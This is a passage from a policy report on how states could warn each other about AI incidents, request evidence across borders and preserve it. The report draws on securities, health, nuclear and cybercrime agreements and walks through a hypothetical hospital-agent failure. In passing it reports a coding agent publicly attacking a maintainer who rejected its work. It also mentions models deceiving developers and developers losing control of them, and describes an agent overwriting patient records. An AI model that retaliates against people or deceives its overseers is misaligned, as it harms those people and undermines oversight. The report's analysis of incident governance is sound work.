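2. No exclusion applies, for example for military uses.
3. The incident is of a kind that needs escalation at once, even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control.
4. The incident shares a root cause with other recent ones, in which case assessors judge them together.
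5. The harm falls into a recognised category and reaches at least level 4 on a five-level scale of severity.
6. Containing the incident requires several countries to coordinate.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. The incident was a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries.

An assessor works through these in order and reaches one of three answers. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

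The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate". The five were an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool, the large numbers of sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, and a network of more than 280 websites planting Russian propaganda in AI training data. An audit cited in the study found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time.

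Two cases were classified as "alert". In one, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents, and found 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The remaining three cases were classified as "discard". Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in an alleged ricin plot in India, and the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets fell under a military exclusion. The third was discarded because AI had not caused any harm. OpenAI had allegedly failed to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting.

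Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and applied them, and they accept that other assessors might have decided differently. The results therefore show how the criteria sort a small, hand-picked set of cases, not how often a real authority would miss an incident. Two of the "escalate" results also depend on a generous reading of the criteria. The Grok images and the psychological harm scored only level 3 in each category of harm, and the scheme has no rule for adding categories together. The researchers escalated them by grouping many small harms into one and judging the total.

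The study is more persuasive where it compares the criteria with the text of actual laws. It identifies four features of the rules that cause authorities to miss incidents.

Most triggers require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only when it has hurt someone or done damage. The developer sees the theft but usually cannot see what the thief does afterwards. The researchers found only one trigger in either the Act or SB 53 that does not require confirmed harm, which is SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers. The Code of Practice narrows the gap for its signatories by listing theft of weights as reportable.

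A second weakness is that the laws judge each incident alone. One image or conversation may do limited harm, while millions do a great deal. EU rules already address this by making banks and other financial firms add up computer failures that share a cause.

Some legal thresholds are also hard to apply. A developer cannot easily tell from its data whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion are clear, but a breach that harms 10,000 people can go unreported under them. The financial rules again fall in between, with measurable limits such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected member states.

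Finally, the laws are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A pattern like this has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of such signs and reporting abnormal rises, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would have to measure the same things in the same way, which they don't do at present.

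All four stem from what the study calls detection asymmetry, which means that developers see most warning signs first and have the least reason to report them. Schwab and colleagues also rely on this argument, but the two papers share two authors, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### How securities regulators warn one another

Securities regulators warn their foreign counterparts through unsolicited assistance, in which one authority sends another information it has not requested. IOSCO's EMMoU lets the recipient use that information to investigate, secure compliance or enforce its own laws without asking the sender for further permission.

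The clause on unsolicited assistance is weak by the test that Schwab and colleagues apply to AI rules. It names the recipients, but it lets the sender alone decide whether information is worth sending, sets no deadline, and provides no consequence for a regulator that stays silent. The same agreement does require signatories to acknowledge a request within seven working days. IOSCO worked on best practices for unsolicited assistance in 2024, which suggests that its members saw room to use the clause better.

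Such a loose clause can still work among securities regulators because the sender of a tip usually has little to lose. A regulator that notices suspicious trading by a foreign client has no stake in protecting the client, and it may later want a tip in return. In an AI incident, the state with the best information may be the developer's home state, which has jobs, tax revenue and national prestige to lose. It could truthfully say that it had considered sharing the information and thought it unlikely to help anyone.

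The clause also serves only law enforcement. If nobody in D has broken a rule, an official in C could reasonably conclude that D had nothing to investigate. An AI version would have to cover dangers as well as violations of the law.

IOSCO also runs a public warning system, the International Securities and Commodities Alerts Network (I-SCAN), launched in 2025. It collects alerts from regulators around the world about firms that appear to offer investments illegally. Anyone can search it by a firm's name, including a bank deciding whether to pass on a payment or an online platform deciding whether to carry an advertisement. A regulator can issue one alert without knowing which countries the firm will target next.

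An AI register could copy this by listing faulty versions of a system, so that D's hospitals could check the version they run. But a public alert about a fraudster helps almost only his potential victims, whereas one about a weakness in an AI agent also helps people who want to attack it. Exploitable faults would therefore have to go on a restricted list for authorities first and be published after the developer has supplied a fix.

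### Duties to notify in health and nuclear law

Two treaties make warning an obligation of the state itself. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, a government must assess a worrying event within 48 hours. If the event may be an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new type of human influenza, or SARS always requires notification. For any other event, officials consider whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it risks spreading abroad, and whether it risks provoking restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these four criteria are met, they must notify the WHO. Gomez and colleagues modelled their list of incidents for immediate escalation on the four diseases that always require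 notification.

The WHO can follow up reports from other sources without waiting for the government concerned. It can ask the state to verify them, and the state must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. A state must also report evidence of certain risks outside its own territory. The WHO passes what it learns to other governments, at first through a restricted website.

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. Swedish workers had detected the fallout before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Under the convention, a party must notify "forthwith" any state that an accident may physically affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and it is required even if a release of radioactive material is only likely. Each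 party must also name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

Neither treaty penalizes governments for failing to report, and some do fail to report. The WHO's office in China learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a statement on a city health commission's website. It asked for verification the next day, and Chinese officials gave it information on 3 January. Reporting promptly can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and other countries banned flights from the region within days. A state that hosts a leading AI company would expect similar restrictions on its exports if it reported an incident.

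The treaties still do more than the securities clause. A government that hides an outbreak breaks a rule that sets a deadline for reporting, and an international body has the right to question it. The health regulations would suit AI better than the nuclear convention, because the convention relies on the country where the accident happened to work out who is at risk. Wind and distance help that country predict who fallout will reach, but an AI system reaches whoever has bought it, and often only the developer has a complete list of buyers.

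### When A, C and D would learn of the fault

Suppose that State A has California's law and that States C and D have the EU's. Article 73 is in full operation, and the hospital agent is classed as high-risk. The developer trained the underlying model itself, and the model is large enough for California's rules to apply. One patient falls seriously ill after missing treatment, and the hospitals restore their records from copies. The four states have no agreement on warnings.

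- 1 March: The agent cancels appointments and overwrites records at nine hospitals in C. Staff disconnect it and call the developer in A.
- 2 March: The hospitals discover that they all use the same agent and tell C's AI authority. C learns of the incident from its own hospitals and does not yet know the cause.
- 3 March: The two-day limit for critical infrastructure passes. The developer sends nothing, on the view that a disruption the hospitals have repaired was not irreversible.
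- 16 March: The 15-day limits expire in both countries. C's authority receives the developer's report on the injured patient, with a first explanation of the fault. A's authority receives one only if the developer accepts that it lost control of the model. If the developer calls the event an ordinary software fault, A may never hear of it officially.
- 31 March: The cloud provider in B deletes the logs from 1 March.

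D does not appear on this list because no law requires anybody to inform it. Its authority might read about the case in the press or hear from a local customer whom the developer had warned. Otherwise, it would learn when the agent failed in D. C's authority may be willing to warn D but not know that anybody there uses the agent.

Suppose the four states have accepted a rule like the one for disease. C's authority learns of the incident on 2 March, has until 4 March to assess it, and must notify a central body by 5 March. That body asks A's authority the same day where else the version is running. A's authority gets the customer list from the developer and replies by 6 March, and D receives a warning that evening. B learns of the incident at the same time, 25 days before the logs disappear.

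The faster version depends on assumptions that may not hold. The nine hospitals might take weeks to realise that an agent, and not a network fault, had damaged their records. A's authority could send only an acknowledgement within its 24 hours, which the health regulations allow. It might also have no power to demand the customer list, since California's law lets the emergency office do little more than receive reports. Legislators could easily remove that last obstacle by requiring developers to state, in their first report, every country where the same version of the agent is running and where the logs are.

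## Requesting evidence from another state

Suppose State D gets its warning in time. State C still doesn't know why the agent failed, and the logs it needs to find out are on a server in State B. C's authority has to ask B's authority to obtain them. Securities regulators routinely send each other requests like this, and the EMMoU sets out the procedure.

### Writing the request

The requesting authority fills in a standard form. Under IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016), it must give:

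- the facts of the case and the purpose of the request
- the evidence it wants and how that evidence would help
- anything it knows about who holds the evidence, or where
- any precautions to take while collecting it
- the reasons for any deadline
- the laws that someone may have broken

The MMoU has the same list apart from the deadline. The EMMoU's form also has spaces for a chronology, account numbers, the period the documents should cover, the language of any interview and the investigators' preferred file format.

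*IOSCO MMoU/EMMoU Training Workshop* (蘇 and 彭, 2020), written by two employees of Taiwan's securities regulator, records the advice that instructors gave at an IOSCO course in Kuala Lumpur in November 2019. The instructors told regulators to explain why the evidence they request matters to the case, for instance that a document would prove a relationship between two suspects. They also advised ranking the items requested. A regulator that wants seven years of bank records should say which year matters most, so that those records can be sent first. Clear requests get faster answers because they prompt fewer follow-up questions.

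Regulators often have to request evidence before they understand the case. The Swiss law firm Borel & Barbey's *Newsletter Banking & Finance* (2025) explains that a foreign regulator's account of the facts may contain gaps or even contradictions, because the evidence it receives should resolve them. In 1983 the Swiss Supreme Court applied a stricter standard to the SEC's first request in the Santa Fe case, which was made under a criminal treaty, and refused it for lack of facts. An AI authority would need the more lenient standard, because in the first days after an incident it can describe the damage but probably not the cause.

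In urgent cases, the EMMoU lets the requesting authority ask orally or in a short email and send the full request afterwards, while the MMoU allows a telephone call or fax followed by an original signed document. Two regulators that have signed the EMMoU use it for all their requests to each other. If one has signed only the MMoU, the MMoU applies, although a regulator with wider powers may still choose to use them.

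### Carrying it out

The requested authority has seven working days to acknowledge the request and name a contact person. If the requesting authority later asks for an update, the requested authority has another seven working days to report its progress and when it expects to deliver. The MMoU sets neither deadline.

The requested authority first checks its own files. To obtain anything else, it uses its domestic powers, following its own country's procedure and with staff it has chosen. A witness therefore keeps the rights that local law gives any other witness, which may include the right to silence. IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EMMoU explains that signatories must be able to punish a person who fails to turn up for an interview, but not necessarily one who turns up and refuses to answer.

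Evidence gathered under one country's rules may not satisfy a court in another. The two authorities are therefore supposed to discuss their legal requirements beforehand. The requesting authority can use the form to ask for testimony under oath or for a file in its original format. The authorities are also supposed to consult if the work looks expensive. Cost could matter more in AI cases, where an authority might need to copy very large logs or pay for tests on a model.

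A foreign investigator can attend an interview if local law allows it. Under the MMoU, the visitor may only supply questions for a local official to ask. Under the EMMoU, the visitor may join in the questioning. This would be an advantage in an AI case, because an engineer's answer often raises a follow-up question that only someone who knows the incident would think to ask.

### The evidence a regulator can ask for

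The MMoU covers witness statements and bank, trading and ownership records. The EMMoU adds records of orders that never went through, which matter because some manipulators place orders they intend to cancel. It also covers tracing money into other assets, such as a house or a painting.

The ACFIT powers take their name from the initials of five kinds of help:

- **Audit papers.** These are the notes and correspondence that auditors produce while checking a company's accounts. The regulator must be able to get them from anyone who has them, including auditors and companies that it doesn't supervise.
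- **Compelled attendance.** The regulator must be able to make a person appear for an interview.
- **Freezing assets.** A regulator without the power to freeze assets for a foreign authority can still sign, but it must tell the authority what it knows about the assets and help it through the local legal procedure.
- **Internet records.** These show a subscriber's name, address, payment details and network addresses, and when each session began and ended.
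- **Telephone records.** These show who a subscriber called, who called the subscriber, and when and for how long they spoke.

The internet and telephone records do not include the content of calls or messages. A separate clause covers that content, but only where a firm that the regulator supervises has kept it. Investment firms often record their traders' calls, so securities regulators can use this clause. It would not help C, because a securities regulator does not supervise an ordinary cloud provider. The EMMoU would let C find out who logged in to the agent's account and from where, but would not clearly cover the log of what the agent then did. An AI agreement would have to list logs of agents' actions explicitly.

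Lawyers at Baker McKenzie explain in IFLR's *Best practice for IOSCO cooperation standards* why the new powers are useful to Hong Kong's regulator. Audit papers help it reconstruct transactions in corporate fraud cases, and many people who trade on its market place their orders from abroad. Other regulators find the powers harder to acquire. The instructors in Kuala Lumpur described secrecy laws that prevented a regulator from obtaining audit papers, merely symbolic fines for missing an interview, and powers to freeze assets that a regulator could use only in its own investigations.

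Access to internet and telephone records is uneven even among EMMoU signatories. Roughly two-thirds of them had all five powers, according to the list that Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) published in December 2025. The regulators of Britain, Switzerland, Australia and South Korea were among those that had signed without the internet and telephone powers.

### When the conduct is lawful in the requested state

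Neither the MMoU nor the EMMoU requires dual illegality, meaning that the conduct be illegal in both states. This prevents refusals and saves time. If help depended on dual illegality, the requested authority would first have to work out how its own law would treat facts that neither side yet knew, and the suspect could contest its conclusion in court. The SEC's requests to Switzerland in the Santa Fe case ran into these problems.

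An AI agreement needs the same approach because State B's cloud provider, like the London hotel that held telephone records in the Santa Fe case, is a bystander and may have broken no law in B. If the duty to help covered only an agreed list of incidents, B would not have to assist with cases about banned speech.

The requesting authority must still name a law of its own that someone may have broken. C's authority could do this, since it can investigate whether the agent met the safety requirements for high-risk systems. But a state without an AI law would have nothing to name, even if the damage was worst there. An authority that wanted to study a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, might have the same difficulty. An AI agreement should allow requests made to prevent further harm, even without a suspected violation.

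### No deadline for the evidence

The seven-day limits in the EMMoU apply only to messages about the request. The requested authority must deliver the evidence itself "in a timely manner", taking into account the request's complexity and any deadline that the requesting authority has explained. The MMoU does not contain even this requirement.

It is hard to establish how long delivery takes in practice, because IOSCO surveys its signatories and collects statistics from them every year but does not appear to publish average response times. The nearest evidence is its 2017 survey, in which about 54 per cent of signatories picked the timeliness of responses as their most important issue, according to 蘇 and 彭, ahead of compliance with the standard form (17 per cent) and legal authority to obtain information (14 per cent). This suggests that many regulators worry about speed, but it doesn't measure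 delays. The 2018 survey used different headings, and 53 per cent chose the execution of requests, so the two results can't show whether responses were getting faster.

A state's own procedures can delay its response to a request, as in Switzerland. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, receives several hundred foreign requests a year, one of the highest totals for any authority, according to FINMA's *National and international cooperation*. Before FINMA sends a bank client's data abroad, it normally needs the client's agreement. If the client objects, FINMA must issue a formal ruling, which the client can challenge in the Federal Administrative Court.

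FINMA normally warns clients before it transfers their information, but its *Incoming requests from abroad* describes an exception when the foreign authority can show that a warning would compromise the investigation, for example because suspects might destroy evidence or move their assets. FINMA then tells the client after the transfer, and the client can only ask for a finding that the transfer was unlawful.

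Foreign regulators complain that the client procedure significantly limits the help they get, according to *Switzerland boosts administrative cooperation between international authorities* by the international law firm CMS. CMS adds that only Liechtenstein involves clients to a similar degree. But FINMA cites IOSCO statistics as evidence that foreign authorities are mostly satisfied with how it handles their requests. Both accounts may be true if most requests fall under the exception or meet no objection. The law firm Bär & Karrer (2025) reported a Swiss proposal to remove the client's right to be heard in cases of suspected insider trading or market manipulation abroad.

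There is a reasonable argument against a fixed deadline for evidence. A request may need only one document from the regulator's files, or it may need a court order and six interviews. Any deadline would be too generous for simple requests or impossible for difficult ones, and regulators would soon stop taking it seriously. The instructors in Kuala Lumpur recommended other ways to save time. They told requested authorities to send evidence in parts as it arrives, even if they have opened their own investigation, and advised regulators to get to know their foreign colleagues before they need urgent help.

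Securities regulators can manage without a deadline because most of their evidence is kept for years. If banks and brokers keep trading records for five years, a request that takes nine months is frustrating but can still succeed. Internet and telephone records can disappear much sooner, and neither agreement provides for an order to preserve them while the requested authority considers the request.

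### Preserving data first

The Convention on Cybercrime addresses the same problem for police investigating computer crime. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in Budapest in 2001, and about 80 states have joined. Each must run a contact point, available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, that can give technical advice, have data preserved and help collect evidence.

The convention separates preserving data from handing it over. An investigator first asks the other state to have specific data preserved. The investigator need only give the authority, the offence, the data, the reason for preserving it, and notice that a full request will follow. The other state then orders the company holding the data to keep it unchanged for at least 60 days, without showing it to anybody. Once the full request arrives, the company must keep the data until the authorities decide on the request.

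States agreed more easily on speed for preservation because preserving data intrudes little on privacy. Under the convention, a state generally cannot require that the conduct be a crime under its own law before it preserves the data, though it may reserve a limited right to do so. It can apply that test later, and take months over it, when it decides whether to hand the data over. If the requested state finds from the preserved data that a company in another country carried part of the communication, it must quickly disclose enough to identify that company. This would be useful in AI cases, where a hospital's request to an agent may pass through several companies' systems.

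However, C could not use the Budapest network for a regulatory breach alone. The convention covers evidence of crimes, and its contact points are usually in police forces or prosecutors' offices. C's police would first need to open a criminal investigation, perhaps into negligent injury. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) raises the same limitation and adds that only states that have joined the convention can use the network.

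AI regulators already issue preservation orders within their own jurisdictions. In response to sexualised images generated by Grok, the European Commission ordered X, the platform on which Grok runs, to keep all its internal documents about the chatbot. An AI agreement would need to let each authority issue such orders on another's behalf, to cloud providers as well as developers.

Just Security proposes speeding up the whole process through binding commitments by national AI safety institutes to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. That is realistic for information the institutes already have, but not for evidence held by a company, because the British and American institutes cannot compel a company to produce anything. A 24-hour deadline would work better for preserving evidence, which needs only a short order to one company and can be reversed if it is a mistake.

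### What an AI authority would ask for

Most of the evidence that securities regulators exchange has a rough equivalent in an AI incident.

| Evidence under the securities agreements | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Records of orders and trades, including orders that never went through | Logs of prompts and of the agent's actions, including failed attempts | No common rule on how long companies keep logs |
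| Identity of the person who owns or controls an account | Identity of the organisation that deployed the agent and of the account holder | Several companies may each control part of the system |
| Bank records that trace money | Records of the files and systems that the agent changed | The victims hold many of these themselves |
| Audit papers | Safety evaluations by the developer or an outside tester | Developers write many of them about their own products |
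| Compelled attendance | Interviews with engineers and evaluators | Close match |
| Internet and telephone subscriber records | Cloud account details, network addresses and login times | Close match |
| Recorded calls and messages at supervised firms | Transcripts of users' conversations with a model | May contain patients' or users' private information |
| Asset freeze | Suspension of an account or of one version of a model | Affects users who had nothing to do with the incident |
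| **No counterpart** | Model weights | A copy is the product itself |
| **No counterpart** | Re-running the model | Produces new evidence instead of retrieving old records |
| **No counterpart** | Training data | Often too large to send abroad, and may include other people's data |

Evidence requests should cover failed attempts, as the EMMoU covers unexecuted orders. If the agent tried to delete records at a tenth hospital but lacked permission, investigators would learn a good deal about the fault from that attempt, even though it harmed nobody.

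Safety evaluations are less like audit papers than they seem. An auditor is a separate firm that must by law keep its working papers, and a regulator can compare what the auditor found with what the company published. A developer may test its own model, choose which results to write down, and keep them only as long as it likes. An authority that asks for evaluations should therefore ask for the test inputs and raw outputs as well as the report, so its own experts can check the conclusions.

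Suspending a model also affects more people than freezing money, which affects the suspect and perhaps a few business partners. If A's authority suspended the hospital agent everywhere, it would protect patients in D but could also disrupt hospitals that depend on the agent and have had no trouble with it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine those that refuse. An authority could use such a power more narrowly by suspending one version, or by switching off only the agent's ability to change records.

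The EMMoU has no provision for evidence that investigators must create. The clearest example involves model weights. A regulator loses nothing by sending a copy of a bank statement abroad, but anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model. States would be reluctant to send them, and C probably wouldn't need them, since its experts mainly want to see how the model behaves.

Testers would check whether an AI agent's failure recurs by re-running the task. They would need more than access to the model, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the tools it could use and the records it was reading at the time. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one successful run proves little, and the testers would have to repeat the task many times. They would also need the version that failed, which the developer may already have replaced.

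The best arrangement would be for A's authority, or a technical institute working for it, to run the tests in A without moving the weights. C's engineers could attend and propose inputs, as a foreign investigator can attend an interview and question a witness.

### State C's request to State B

Suppose that the four states have signed an agreement that copies the EMMoU's procedure and covers prompt and action logs, and that B's authority can order a cloud provider to hand them over. The developer's report reaches C on 16 March. It names the cloud provider in B and adds that the trouble may have begun with an update on 20 February. C's authority sends this email two days later:

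> The AI authority of State C asks the AI authority of State B for urgent help, and will send a full signed request later. On 1 March an AI agent cancelled appointments and overwrote patient records at nine hospitals in State C, and one patient became seriously ill after missing treatment. The developer, in State A, believes that an update on 20 February may have caused the fault. State C's authority is investigating whether the agent met the accuracy requirements in State C's AI law. It does not suspect the cloud provider in State B of breaking any law. It needs the following records, in this order: logs of the agent's prompts and actions, including failed attempts, from 20 to 28 February; the same logs for 1 March; and records of who changed the agent's settings between 20 February and 1 March. The annex gives the provider's name and the developer's account number. The provider deletes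 logs after 30 days, so the earliest will disappear on 22 March. State C's authority asks State B's authority to have the provider copy all the records by 19 March and to arrange delivery afterwards. The provider should make the copies before it tells the account holder, who may be able to delete the logs. State C's authority would like the files in their original format, and would like one of its engineers to attend any interview with the provider's staff.

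C has ranked the records by when the provider will delete them. The instructors in Kuala Lumpur advised ranking by importance, which works for records that will still exist next year. The logs from 1 March are probably the most important, but the provider will delete the logs from the day of the update nine days earlier.

The EMMoU has no equivalent to C's request for copies by 19 March. B's authority could agree to it under the general promise to give the fullest help its law permits, but it wouldn't have to. If 1 March is a Monday and there are no public holidays, the EMMoU's deadlines and a preservation rule like the one in the Budapest Convention would lead to very different results.

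| Date | Under the EMMoU's deadlines | With a preservation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | C sends its request | C sends its request |
| 19 March | | B orders the provider to keep the logs |
| 22 March | The provider deletes the logs from 20 February | The provider keeps them |
| 29 March | Last day for B to acknowledge the request | |
| 31 March | The provider deletes the logs from 1 March | The provider keeps them |
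| 7 April | Last day for B's progress report, if C asked for one on 29 March | |
| 18 May | | The order can end, unless C has sent its full request |

B's authority could meet every deadline in the EMMoU and still have nothing to send. A conscientious official would call the provider on the first day, and regulators who know each other well often do much better than the EMMoU requires. But C can't count on that from a state it has never worked with.

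Asking sooner would help only a little. Suppose the hospitals' contracts named the cloud provider and C wrote on 3 March. B could wait until 12 March to acknowledge the request and, if C asked about progress that day, until 23 March to reply. That would leave eight days for B to draft an order, serve it on the provider and receive the logs, and the logs from the day of the update would already be gone.

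C can more quickly ask the developer to tell its cloud provider to keep the logs, which requires no foreign authority. A developer that wants to find the fault has good reason to agree, but one that fears a fine might be less willing, and its contract with the provider may let it have the logs deleted at any time. C should therefore ask the developer and B's authority on the same day. It should also write to A's authority, because the developer could replace the faulty version before anyone has tested it.

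## Protecting shared evidence and limiting its use

If State B's authority secures the logs in time, it still has to decide whether to hand them over. They contain patients' medical details and the records of a local company's customer. Once a copy reaches State C, B's authority can no longer control it. C's officials might pass it to another ministry, or a newspaper might get hold of it. Securities regulators have the same worries about sharing bank records. The IOSCO agreements therefore rest on the recipient's promises to use the evidence only for agreed purposes and to keep it confidential.

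### What a recipient may do with the evidence

Under IOSCO's EMMoU, an authority may use the information it receives for the purpose stated in its request and for anything within the "general framework" of that purpose. This framework is broad enough for an authority that requested bank records to investigate insider dealing to use them in a civil case or an administrative hearing, or to help criminal prosecutors. The authority may also share the records with a self-regulatory organisation, such as a stock exchange that polices its own members, if that body supervises the conduct and will follow the same rules. It needs the requested authority's written consent before using the records for any other purpose.

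In its email to B, C named one purpose, finding out whether the agent met the accuracy requirements in C's AI law. If the logs also showed that a hospital clerk had been selling patients' data, C would need B's consent before using the logs against the clerk.

The promise of confidentiality covers requests, replies, consultations and unsolicited tips. The requested authority may not reveal that a request exists unless the requesting authority agrees in writing, since a suspect who hears of one can move money or destroy files. If a court or anyone else with the legal power to do so demands the material, the authority that receives the demand must notify the other authority before complying, and must claim any available legal exemption. A regulator that leaves the EMMoU is still bound by both promises.

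Because the agreement is non-binding, its promises depend on domestic law. The US Exchange Act lets the SEC keep a foreign regulator's records from the public if that regulator states that disclosure would break its own law. The SEC cannot use this provision to withhold records from Congress or from a court hearing a case that the US government has brought. A regulator without such a law might have to release the records to any journalist who requested them.

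The EMMoU gives private people no right to suppress evidence. Anyone who wants to keep it out of a trial must rely on the law of the country holding the trial, as two British bankers did successfully in 2017.

### United States v. Allen

Libor was an interest rate meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. For the dollar rate, 16 banks each submitted an estimate every day. A trade association discarded the four highest and four lowest and averaged the rest. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result, so a bank could profit by skewing its estimate.

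Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti worked on these estimates in the London office of Rabobank, a Dutch bank. An American jury found that they had adjusted the estimates between roughly 2006 and 2008 to help the bank's traders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Analyzes Second Circuit Reversal of Rabobank Libor Convictions* (2017).

Both countries were investigating by 2013. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could compel witnesses to answer questions, and those who refused could face prison. In return, prosecutors could not use the answers directly against the witness, though they could follow leads from them. American law gives witnesses more protection. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody may be forced to testify against himself in a criminal case. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors who charge someone after compelled testimony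 must prove that all their evidence came from sources independent of that testimony.

The two governments had planned for this difference. The appeal court's opinion, attached to the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2018), describes a "wall" between the investigations. The US Justice Department interviewed witnesses before the FCA did.

The plan failed because a third Rabobank employee, Paul Robson, read the transcripts of Allen's and Conti's compelled interviews. Robson, who submitted the bank's estimates for the yen, told the FCA in January 2013 that nothing improper had happened. That November the FCA opened a case against him and, following its normal procedure, sent him the evidence, including the transcripts. He read them over two or three days, underlined passages and took about five pages of notes. The FCA then halted its case so that the Americans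 could prosecute him. He pleaded guilty in August 2014 and became a witness against his former colleagues. He was the only source for the claim that Allen had instructed others to take traders' requests into account.

The jury convicted both men on all counts in November 2015, and the judge sentenced Allen to two years in prison and Conti to a year and a day. In July 2017 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, reversed the convictions and dismissed the charges. Its reasoning had four steps:

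1. The Fifth Amendment forbids the use of compelled testimony at an American trial, so it makes no difference that a foreign government did the compelling, or that it acted lawfully.
2. Prosecutors who call a witness who has read such testimony closely must prove that the reading did not shape, alter or affect the evidence.
3. Robson's general assurance that it had not was insufficient, because his account had changed after he read the transcripts.
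4. The error mattered, because Robson had supplied important evidence to both the grand jury that brought the charges and the trial jury.

The US government had warned that a careless foreign regulator could now ruin an American prosecution, and that a hostile government could do so deliberately by forcing a suspect to testify and publishing the answers. The judges replied that American prosecutors already face the risk of carelessness at home, since Congress and the states can also grant witnesses immunity. They did not decide what should happen in a case of deliberate sabotage, but suggested that testimony might not count as compelled if the suspect had never faced a real threat of punishment. They wrote that, in practice, the US government bears the risk of poor coordination, rather than the people under investigation.

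The EMMoU's rules on use would not have saved the case. They make the recipient's use of testimony subject to any legal restrictions, but they cover only what one authority sends another. Here the FCA sent the transcripts to a suspect in its own proceedings, as its procedure required. The two governments had controlled American prosecutors' access to the testimony but overlooked that a future witness could see it.

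### What to settle before an interview

*Allen* suggests that authorities should agree on several points before either of them compels anyone to speak:

- which countries might bring criminal charges, and against whom
- whether the interview must be compulsory, and who goes first
- whether the witness's protection covers only the answers or also any leads from them
- who will receive the transcript, including suspects who have a right to see the evidence against them
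- whether investigators have already recorded the accounts of people who might read it and later testify

Prosecutors usually satisfy *Kastigar* by proving the last point. If Robson had accused Allen and Conti before he saw the transcripts, prosecutors could have shown that his evidence did not come from them. But in his only recorded account from that time, he denied everything.

These precautions are harder to take after an AI incident, because everyone who runs the system needs an explanation quickly. Suppose State A's authority compels one of the developer's engineers to explain the hospital agent's fault, then circulates the transcript to C, D and the hospitals. If A has a rule like the American one and later prosecutes the engineer, many of its witnesses may have read the testimony. A summary without the engineer's name would reduce the risk but not remove it, since the American rule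 also covers leads drawn from the testimony. A's authority could instead require the developer to explain the fault in writing. Under American law, a company has no right against self-incrimination, so its answers would not create this problem in a case against it.

### Personal data leaving Europe

A different law threatened the whole exchange of evidence with Europe. Ronco and Farmer (2019), in *EDPB Issues First Opinion on Administrative Arrangements Under the GDPR*, explain that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Such transfers generally need specific safeguards unless the European Commission has judged the destination's data protection adequate. Evidence of insider dealing is largely personal data, such as names, account numbers and telephone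 records. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, a European regulator's routine reply to a regulator outside the EEA could therefore break the law. The GDPR has an exception for important public interests, but data protection authorities interpret it narrowly and resist its use for regular transfers.

The GDPR also accepts an "administrative arrangement" between public authorities as a safeguard (ESMA, *EU and global securities regulators welcome agreement on data transfer*, 2019). ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, drafted one with IOSCO. After several rounds of discussion, they sent it to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities (EDPB, 2019). The Board received the draft on 2 January 2019 and adopted its opinion, its first on an arrangement of this kind, on 12 February. In March, the EU's own data protection supervisor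 authorised ESMA to use the arrangement, on condition that ESMA report any suspension of transfers (EDPS, 2019).

Authorities that sign the arrangement agree to use personal data only for the purpose of the transfer, request no more than they need, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. They must obtain the sender's consent before passing the data on, with limited exceptions. People can ask to see or correct their data, unless doing so would harm an investigation, and can seek redress. If a recipient breaks the terms, the sender can stop transferring data.

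By the end of 2024, 63 authorities had signed, 30 in the EEA and 33 outside it, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024*. Roughly 100 of the MMoU's 130 signatories are outside the EEA, so only about a third of that group had joined. Some of the others may rarely receive European data, or may be in countries whose data protection the Commission has judged adequate. An assessment group surveys the members every two years to check that the safeguards work.

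AI authorities can't use this arrangement, because it covers only financial supervisors. They could copy most of its text, which data protection authorities have examined, and should have their own version approved before an incident. In the four-state case, if the GDPR applied in B, B's authority would need a legal basis to send C the logs, even though all the patients live in C. Health data also needs stronger protection than account numbers. B's authority could ask the provider to replace patients' names with codes, which would limit the harm from a leak. The authority would still have to treat the logs as personal data, because C's hospitals could match the codes to their own records.

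### What a leak could do

Besides personal data, an AI incident report may contain information that has no equivalent in a bank statement.

| Content | Who could suffer from a leak | How to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as how a developer trains or protects a model | The developer | In confidence, with a ban on commercial use |
| Users' conversations | The users and anyone they mention | In extracts, without names where possible |
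| A weakness that the developer has not yet fixed | Everyone running the system | Immediately, but only with authorities that need it |
| Instructions for causing serious harm, such as making a weapon | The public | As a description, without the instructions |

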